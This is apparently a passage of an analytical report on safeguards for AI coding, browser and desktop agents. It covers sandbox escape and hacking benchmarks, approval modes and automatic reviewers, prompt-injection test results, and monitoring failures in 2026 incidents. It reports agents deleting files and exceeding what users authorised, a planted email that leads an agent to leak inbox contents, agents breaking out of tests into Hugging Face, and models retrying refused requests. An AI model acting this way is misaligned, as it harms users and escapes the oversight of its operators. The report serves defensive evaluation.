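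Vendors can still get the third control wrong. Cursor's sandbox had rules based on file paths, which failed because Git doesn't require its folder to have the usual name. The control also doesn't cover the Python finding, where the agent changed a program and not a configuration file. For that, an operator needs another of NVIDIA's measures, sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. NVIDIA only recommends this measure, but judging by Pillar's findings, it should be mandatory wherever the editor runs helpers automatically.

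The three controls do not include lists of permitted or forbidden commands, which NVIDIA regards as a useful extra at most. Research supports this view. In ShellSieve, a study Rashidi describes, a language model proposed ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, and the researchers tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The Codex flaw shows that a list of permitted commands can also fail if it checks only the command's name.

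NVIDIA also recommends deleting and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, because old ones accumulate credentials, code and tools from earlier work. Without regular rebuilding, an operator may test a new sandbox but later run agents in one that contains much more.

### How quickly the results age

When SandboxEscapeBench came out in March 2026, no tested model had solved a task at the two hardest levels. Within about two months, Marchand and colleagues added results for a model that solved every task at those levels. The benchmark can no longer show whether one leading model is much better than another at escaping, although it can still be used to compare weaker models.

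Tests of network hacking have become outdated at a similar rate. They indicate what an agent could do after escaping a sandbox, though they don't measure the escape itself. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

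AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

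GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, was also much faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 over 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

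AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer's agent would do with the safeguards on. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test also used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. These conditions make it hard to estimate how the models would do against a real company whose staff monitor its systems. They matter less for an operator choosing a sandbox, because many developers' machines are less carefully secured than Zero Energy and also have nobody monitoring them.

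Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. These challenges involve finding previously unknown flaws, so they test some of what SandboxEscapeBench leaves out.

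A model that does poorly on the hardest test may still be unsafe to run in a weak sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on it with its cybersecurity filters off.

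## Approval prompts and automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted a particular action. An agent allowed to push code to a company's repository can often delete branches there too. Claude Code and Codex therefore also screen individual tool calls, and can run a call, refuse it, ask the user for approval, or send it to a second model for automatic review.

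### The order of the checks

Claude Code applies the operator's deny rules first. According to Anthropic, a matching deny rule blocks the call in every permission mode. Claude Code then applies the session's permission mode, followed by allow rules, which approve the calls they match. If none of these approves or blocks the call, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic currently offers six permission modes:

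- Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access.
- Accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder and run common file commands there, including deletion.
- Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan.
- Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.
- Don't-ask mode refuses any call that would otherwise need the user's approval.
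- Bypass mode approves almost everything that no deny rule blocks.

Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting. With its auto-allow option on, shell commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within the permitted folders and domains, and other commands go through the normal checks. Anthropic documents two defaults that an operator could easily miss. First, if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, unless the operator has set it to stop instead. Second, ask rules, which normally force a prompt, don't apply to commands that auto-allow runs inside the sandbox, so a rule meant to have a person review certain deletions might not produce a prompt.

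By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit inside its workspace and run local commands, but has no network access. Anything further needs approval. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, describes three basic approval policies. "Untrusted" prompts for everything except known-safe read-only commands, "on-request" lets the model decide when to ask, and "never" keeps the agent inside the sandbox without any prompts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, automatic review only changes who decides on a request, from the user to a separate Codex agent, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

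Claude Code's auto mode skips read-only tools and edits within the project but checks most shell commands, whereas Codex does not check actions that its sandbox already allows. Codex therefore depends more on how well the operator has set the sandbox's limits.

### A harmless and a destructive command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) and make sure the tests still pass. The agent proposes two commands. One runs the tests, which need only the project's own files. The other uses the developer's login to delete a batch of branches from the company's code server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar deletion, where the user may have wanted to delete only the local copies.

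| Setup | Running the tests | Deleting the remote branches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Asks the user, unless an allow rule matches | Asks the user, unless an allow rule matches |
| Claude Code, sandbox with auto-allow | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt if the server's domain is permitted; otherwise goes through the normal checks |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Goes to the classifier, which should allow it | Goes to the classifier, which should block it |
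| Claude Code, bypass mode | Runs | Runs, unless a deny rule matches |
| Codex, default settings | Runs in the sandbox | Stops at the network limit and asks the user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Runs in the sandbox without review | Goes to the reviewer, which should refuse unless the user clearly asked for it |
| Codex, full access | Runs | Runs |

In bypass mode and full access, little except the model's own judgement protects the branches. Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that this matters. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the model, in full access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review off, deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

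When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the task. Here the agent could list the branches and ask which ones to delete. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The reviewers also receive different information. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't justify its actions to the classifier, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't check where the agent got a branch name. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic found that including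 similar material made its classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

### How often people approve, and how often they should

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, since most proposed actions are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99%.

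An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

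Habit can explain the decline over a session, but not why testers missed about 83% near the start. That may partly be because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer would presumably do better with a command that would delete their own database, so the 13.6% is probably too low for careful professionals, but it is still a very poor result for a control that many companies rely on.

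Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less artificial but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

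Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode, and OpenAI advises Codex users to write narrow ones.

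Sandboxing removes many approval prompts without anyone having to review the action. Inventive HQ cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in internal use, which dates from the feature's introduction in October 2025. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Many of the 9,280 actions, such as reading a file, might never have needed a prompt, so the snapshot doesn't show that the sandbox alone cut prompts by 93%.

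### How often automatic review is wrong

The companies report two kinds of reviewer error: letting harmful actions through and blocking harmless ones. Their tests differ too much to compare the products directly.

| Product and test | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, overeager actions missed | 52 real cases at Anthropic | 17% |
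| Auto mode, data leaks missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands missed (August 2026) | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Auto-review, requests refused that users had approved | OpenAI staff sessions, March 2026 | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, overeager actions missed | Synthetic cases | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, planted instructions missed | Synthetic cases | 0.7% |

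The 17% is the most informative of these figures because the actions were real. An "overeager" action is one where the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised, as at PocketOS. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

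With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to catch. However, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

OpenAI's 96.1% figure for Auto-review comes from a test that counts a run as a success if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it. A reviewer could pass while letting several harmful actions through, so Vaughan overstates the result in writing that Auto-review catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour.

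Results also depend on how ambiguous the cases are. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an independent test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Few operators will face that mix of requests, but vague instructions are common enough that the figure is still somewhat relevant.

Tests against deliberate attacks give lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a set of attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

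A reviewer may also help less when the agent behaves better. Tenten cites an internal OpenAI test of computer use in which Auto-review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that the reviewer also tends to miss. If so, an operator can't assume that a reviewer's catch rate for one model will hold for another.

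### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones. This proportion is an assumption, but it isn't absurd. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks produced serious flags in 0.135% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. A task can contain many actions, so the harmful share of actions is probably lower than these rates.

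Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Applying the published rates for real actions gives these results:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed, out of 100 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 7 | 8,500 |
| Both stages | 17 | 400 |
| Paid testers, on clearly dangerous commands | About 86 | Not published |

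The slower check spares the company 8,100 needless stops but lets through about ten additional harmful actions. With both stages, the classifier blocks 483 actions, of which 83 are harmful, so nearly five out of six blocks are false alarms. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. The 17 harmful actions it misses could result in anything from a deleted branch to a deleted database.

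If only ten of the actions were harmful, the classifier would miss about two and still raise 400 false alarms. A company therefore can't judge its risk from the number of blocks in its logs, because most of them are false alarms, which increase with the volume of ordinary work.

### OpenAI's test on the Hugging Face runs

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran without Auto-review. OpenAI later tested Auto-review on recorded runs from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it chose them or which actions Auto-review missed.

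OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published six days after the technical report, goes further and says the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be right, since those safeguards include the hacking filters and other protections as well as Auto-review. But the Auto-review result alone wouldn't establish it, because a reviewer can flag most dangerous actions and still fail to stop an attack. The agents also shared what they found, so a single missed action could have helped many of them.

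A retrospective test is weaker than a live one mainly because the recorded agent never reacts to the reviewer. In a live run, an agent whose action is refused might stop, ask for help or try something else, and the recording can't show how that would have changed the rest of the run. The result could therefore be too optimistic, but it could also be too pessimistic, since repeated refusals might have ended a run long before its worst actions.

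The recorded runs also provide little evidence about false alarms, because the assigned task was hacking. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything would have caught most of the dangerous actions but been useless for everyday work. Anthropic's finding that auto mode would have blocked two of its three July incidents has some of the same limitations.

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a test closer to live conditions. Each run begins just after Auto-review has refused a request, and OpenAI observes what the agent does next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same request, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test used office tasks rather than hacking exercises, and OpenAI gives no result for the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

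### Which actions a person should approve

The best argument for asking a person is that the most common mistake in Anthropic's sample concerned the user's intention, and the user knows what they meant. A wrong guess by the reviewer hardly matters if the action can be undone, but an irreversible action is worth a few seconds of the user's time. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says auto mode doesn't replace that review.

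OpenAI has some evidence that having models ask for approval helps. It tested models on workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy telling them when to pause for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate hardly changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy, like the written rules at PocketOS, works only if the model follows it.

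The objection is that people stop reading prompts when there are too many, and the tester study supports it. Showing every command to the testers as well as to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six that auto mode allowed.

But this is an argument against frequent prompts, not against human approval in general. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans describe what the agent is about to do in terms users can judge, and users see them much less often. Some of the rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but they still show that people read plans.

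It therefore makes sense to let the sandbox handle routine work, send most other actions to automatic review, and keep prompts for actions that are both serious and hard to reverse. OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff in a broadly similar way, with a compulsory sandbox, Auto-review on, and approval required for unfamiliar domains. In Claude Code, ask rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode, so an operator can use them for production deployments or database deletions, after checking how the rules interact with the sandbox.

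Prompts probably need to make the danger obvious as well as be rare, because the testers missed many dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Tenten recommends showing the target, the scope and the expected change. A developer who reads "delete 214 branches from the shared server, including other people's" is more likely to notice the problem than one who sees only the command.

Unattended runs need a separate policy for approval prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode, and they reject any call that needs approval but wasn't approved in advance. This default is safe, but it can leave an overnight job unfinished, which will tempt operators to approve more in advance than the job needs.

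## Browser and desktop agents: testing against planted instructions

Approval rules are harder to apply to clicks than to shell commands, and a browser agent often has access to logged-in accounts while it reads pages written by strangers. Before deploying one, an operator needs to know how often it follows instructions planted in a page, and what it could do with those accounts when it follows them.

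### Logged-in sessions and pages written by strangers

When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with each later request to identify the user. When an agent works in that browser, its requests carry the same cookie, so the website usually can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's. The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could misuse it, but an agent running in an employee's everyday browser may start out logged in to the employee's email, the company's bank and several internal tools.

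Anthropic says browsing increases the risk of prompt injection because any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script can carry planted text, and because a browser agent can act on that text in many ways, such as opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to send the attacker the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and follows them. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

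The user may never find out, because people tend to read only an agent's final message, which could be a good summary of the inbox.

### Why planted text still works

A language model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, so it can mistake text on the page for an instruction. Databases had a similar weakness when programs mixed their own commands with text that visitors typed into forms. Programmers dealt with it by sending the two separately, so the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. General-purpose agents have no equally reliable separation. The harness can label a page as untrusted, and developers train models to respect such labels, but training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions on the page.

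The model also can't ignore every instruction it reads, since some are part of the job. A user who asks an agent to follow a supplier's returns procedure wants it to carry out the steps on the supplier's page. The model has to work out what the user authorised, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer made most of its mistakes when judging this.

Data theft through prompt injection requires access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Claude Cowork had all three when PromptArmor demonstrated its file leak. Browser agents tend to have all three from the start. Even opening a web address sends information to whoever runs the site, and an egress allowlist is hard to use when the agent's job is to visit unfamiliar sites.

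Under Anthropic's broader rule, any agent that can read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed. This rule suits browser agents better because an agent can also do harm without sending data to the attacker, for example by cancelling a booking or paying a false invoice.

### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, reports separate injection tests for browser, desktop and coding agents. Anthropic has since upgraded the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The tests involve two safeguards. The first is a set of probes that inspect what each tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The second, auto mode, combines these probes with the classifier that reviews tool calls.

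| Test | Scenarios and attempts | Attacks | Successes without these safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Made against an older model, then reused | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None (auto mode) |
| Desktop | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Optimised on the same 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios (probes) |
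| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Optimised on the same 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios (probes) |

For the browser test, professional red-teamers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models inside Claude Cowork. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the model always encounters the planted text, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in scenarios that Anthropic rates as low severity. Cowork always runs the safeguard probes, so no customer uses it unprotected, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks succeed when the probes run without auto mode.

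No attack succeeded with auto mode, which is a good result, but the test had limits. The attackers hadn't developed these attacks against auto mode and couldn't adjust them when they failed. The sample was also fairly small. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of such situations.

An operator also has to know which model is answering. When one of Anthropic's filters for hacking or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the attacks on it succeeded, or roughly one in six. Attacks on Fable 5.1 itself succeeded less than 1% of the time. A company that tests Fable 5.1 may therefore get a misleading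 result if its test never triggers the switch.

In the desktop test, Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. It succeeded equally often with the probes on, but two successes are too few to show whether the probes help. For the earlier Fable 5, the probes reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 2.50% to 1.93%. Anthropic didn't report a desktop result with auto mode, so the browser result of zero may not hold on the desktop.

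Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Extended thinking, for example, lets a model reason at length before it acts. Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.18% of desktop attempts with extended thinking on and 3.57% with it off.

Desktop agents have still improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 attempts in February 2026 eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used a similar set. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 failed in two scenarios.

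### What a stronger attacker can do

The coding results are weak evidence about agents that work through a screen, but they show how much a test's result depends on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan first used an older version of Shade, which succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

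Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive to the attacker, which practised on the scenarios, while real attackers rarely know the target so well. Repeated attempts would also make a real attacker easier to detect. All the successes recorded for Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the test may be too easy for the models in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for the newest ones. A determined attacker could practise on the model that the operator uses.

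OpenAI has found a similar gap between attackers. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. An operator who hires people to try a few attacks could therefore greatly overestimate how well a model resists them.

OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol separate attacks typed by the user from instructions hidden in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports attack success rates of about 0.05% for the first kind and 3.77% for the second. Only the second figure measures the threat a browser agent faces from strangers. It is an average over OpenAI's own test environments, so it can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against Fable 5.1. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection.

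### The Gray Swan benchmark

A shared benchmark makes it easier to compare developers. Gray Swan built one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and desktop work, in which the planted text is meant to make the agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to it.

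The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, without protections specific to injection, it was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest at desktop work, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. In Anthropic's own tests, coding looked far worse than desktop work because the attacker was stronger, so an operator can't conclude from either set of tests that one kind of agent is inherently safer.

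The benchmark is only partly independent. Gray Swan ran it, but the company also supplies Anthropic with Shade, and Anthropic published these results. Anthropic leaves out models that participants in the public contests had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it also means the reported models haven't been tested against attacks made specifically for them.

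The scores can also go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after fifteen attempts. In the September card, Opus 5's rate is 4.8%, and Fable 5's rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The September results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

### From one attempt to many

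Anthropic measured a 2.64% chance of success for each attempt against a browser agent running the unprotected Fable 5.1. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.9736^10, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one success is about 23%. In Anthropic's test, attackers succeeded at least once in 10 of 110 scenarios, or 9%.

All 29 successes came from ten of the 110 scenarios. Those ten were attempted 100 times in total, a 29% success rate, and at that rate ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success. An operator whose work resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall average of 2.64%, and other operators face a lower one.

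The Decoder also covered an earlier version of the Gray Swan test in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Applying the same calculation there and to the desktop tests gives these results:

| Test, without injection safeguards unless noted | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
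| Fable 5.1, desktop | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (safeguards as tested) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close only for Fable 5.1 on the desktop, where the only two successful attacks happened to fall in different scenarios. It is too high in the other tests because in some scenarios almost every attack fails, however often the attacker tries.

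Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the risk look too low. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. If a thousand agents running the same model read the same email, they may nearly all resist it or nearly all obey it. The company might go months without an incident, then lose the contents of hundreds of inboxes in an afternoon, which the average success rate per attempt wouldn't reveal.

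### Whether injection is now manageable

Better training and safeguards have arguably made prompt injection a manageable risk. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Cheaper models, which companies are likely to use for repetitive browsing, are improving too, as Pogorelec (2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

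Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." His point that no known defence is dependable still seems right, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. But models have improved a great deal since Schneier wrote, so treating his statement as a measure of today's risk would overestimate it.

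Attack success rates of zero haven't held up in later tests. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without any safeguards, but by September a stronger version of Shade was succeeding against the newer Opus 5 nine times in ten. Opus 5 had also resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios before the September test, in which attackers succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios against the model without safeguards. These tests differ in their scenarios and safeguards, so they don't show that any model got worse, but they do show that a zero may depend more on the attacks used than on the model.

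Even at a success rate of 0.07%, about seven attacks would succeed if a company's agents encountered 10,000 attacks as good as those in the desktop test. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many planted instructions an ordinary browser agent encounters, so an operator can't use the test results to estimate how many incidents to expect.

The published rates differ by a factor of ten or more, so they are useful for choosing a model and its settings. They aren't low or stable enough to be the basis for deciding which accounts the agent may use. Operators should make that decision by assuming that an attack will eventually succeed and considering what it could reach. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), open for comment until 18 December, covers ways to manage the consequences of attacks as well as ways to prevent them.

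### Limits on logins, sites and purchases

A separate browser profile is a simple first step. It has its own cookies, saved passwords and history, so the agent starts with none of the employee's logins and the operator can add only those the task needs. But it doesn't protect the accounts the agent is logged in to, and it isn't a sandbox. Anthropic advises running computer use in a dedicated virtual machine, which also keeps the agent away from the rest of the desktop.

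Logged-out use goes further by removing most of the private data from the agent's reach. OpenAI's Atlas browser lets its agent work without the user's logins, and OpenAI recommends this when a task doesn't need an account. If an agent comparing prices on public websites then follows a planted instruction, it can't open the user's email. It might still report a false price or leak whatever the user typed into the request. Booking or ordering usually requires a login, but the operator can often use an account with fewer rights than the employee's own.

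Site limits reduce the number of strangers who can reach the agent and the number of places it can send data. Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in 2025 with permissions for each site, and blocked some categories of sites, such as financial services. These limits work well for an agent that fills in forms on two internal systems. They do much less for one that reads email, because the mail site is trusted but full of text from strangers, and the agent can use it to send messages. Operators can reduce that risk by not letting the same agent both read the inbox and send messages.

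Asking the user to confirm purchases, messages and other sharing of personal data gives them a chance to stop an attack that has already misled the model. As with other approval prompts, its effectiveness depends heavily on what the prompt displays. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url, which covers Atlas and several other products. When it detects that the agent is about to send sensitive conversation data to a third party, it either blocks the action or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. A user expecting a restaurant booking would probably notice a page of private messages in that display, but might approve a prompt that only asked whether to continue to the next page.

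Software outside the model should decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If the model decides, planted text that leads it to send a message could also lead it to act as if the user had already agreed.

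## Monitoring: how OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute discovered the incidents

When an agent goes wrong, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and whether they can stop it. In the three incidents of summer 2026, operators were slow to notice. OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet in late May but didn't shut the tests down until July. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, and AISI's agents had been active for about three days before an alert.

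All three incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. These tests produce alarming activity by design, so an alert is easier to dismiss than one about an ordinary coding agent scanning a company's network. But all three organisations have security staff, and many companies that run agents don't.

Stopping an agent requires a record of its activity, an alert, someone who understands the alert, and a working way to shut the agent down.

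| Episode | Record | Alert | Understanding | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Yes | None reported, but a team saw the activity | Partial | None reported |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Yes | Scanning of the internal network | Partial | Staff advised that it wasn't required |
| OpenAI, 4–5 July | Yes | Failure of the package server | The break-in, but not the importance of the message board | Server offline, tests running again on 7 July |
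| OpenAI, 8–18 July | Yes | None reported | None | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| OpenAI, 19–20 July | Yes | Unusual use of internal accounts | Within a day | Began five and a half hours after the alert |
| Anthropic, January to July | Yes | None | Only in later reviews | Too late, as the runs had ended |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Yes | Traffic through an anonymity network on 28 July | Within minutes | Within an hour of the alert |

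Records existed in every case. What went wrong was mostly that no alert fired or that people didn't act on what they saw.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in use, but nearly six weeks later the leaders handling the July outage still didn't know how important the board was.

A security tool raised the alert on 27 June after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find services that respond. The responders traced it to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using Artifactory, the package server, to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, and two days after the alert they were running their own programs on it.

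This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, because its staff had a record, an alert and a fairly good explanation two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the advice. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains no reasoning by employees. The responders may have thought a port sweep was normal in a hacking test, though that wouldn't make it safe.

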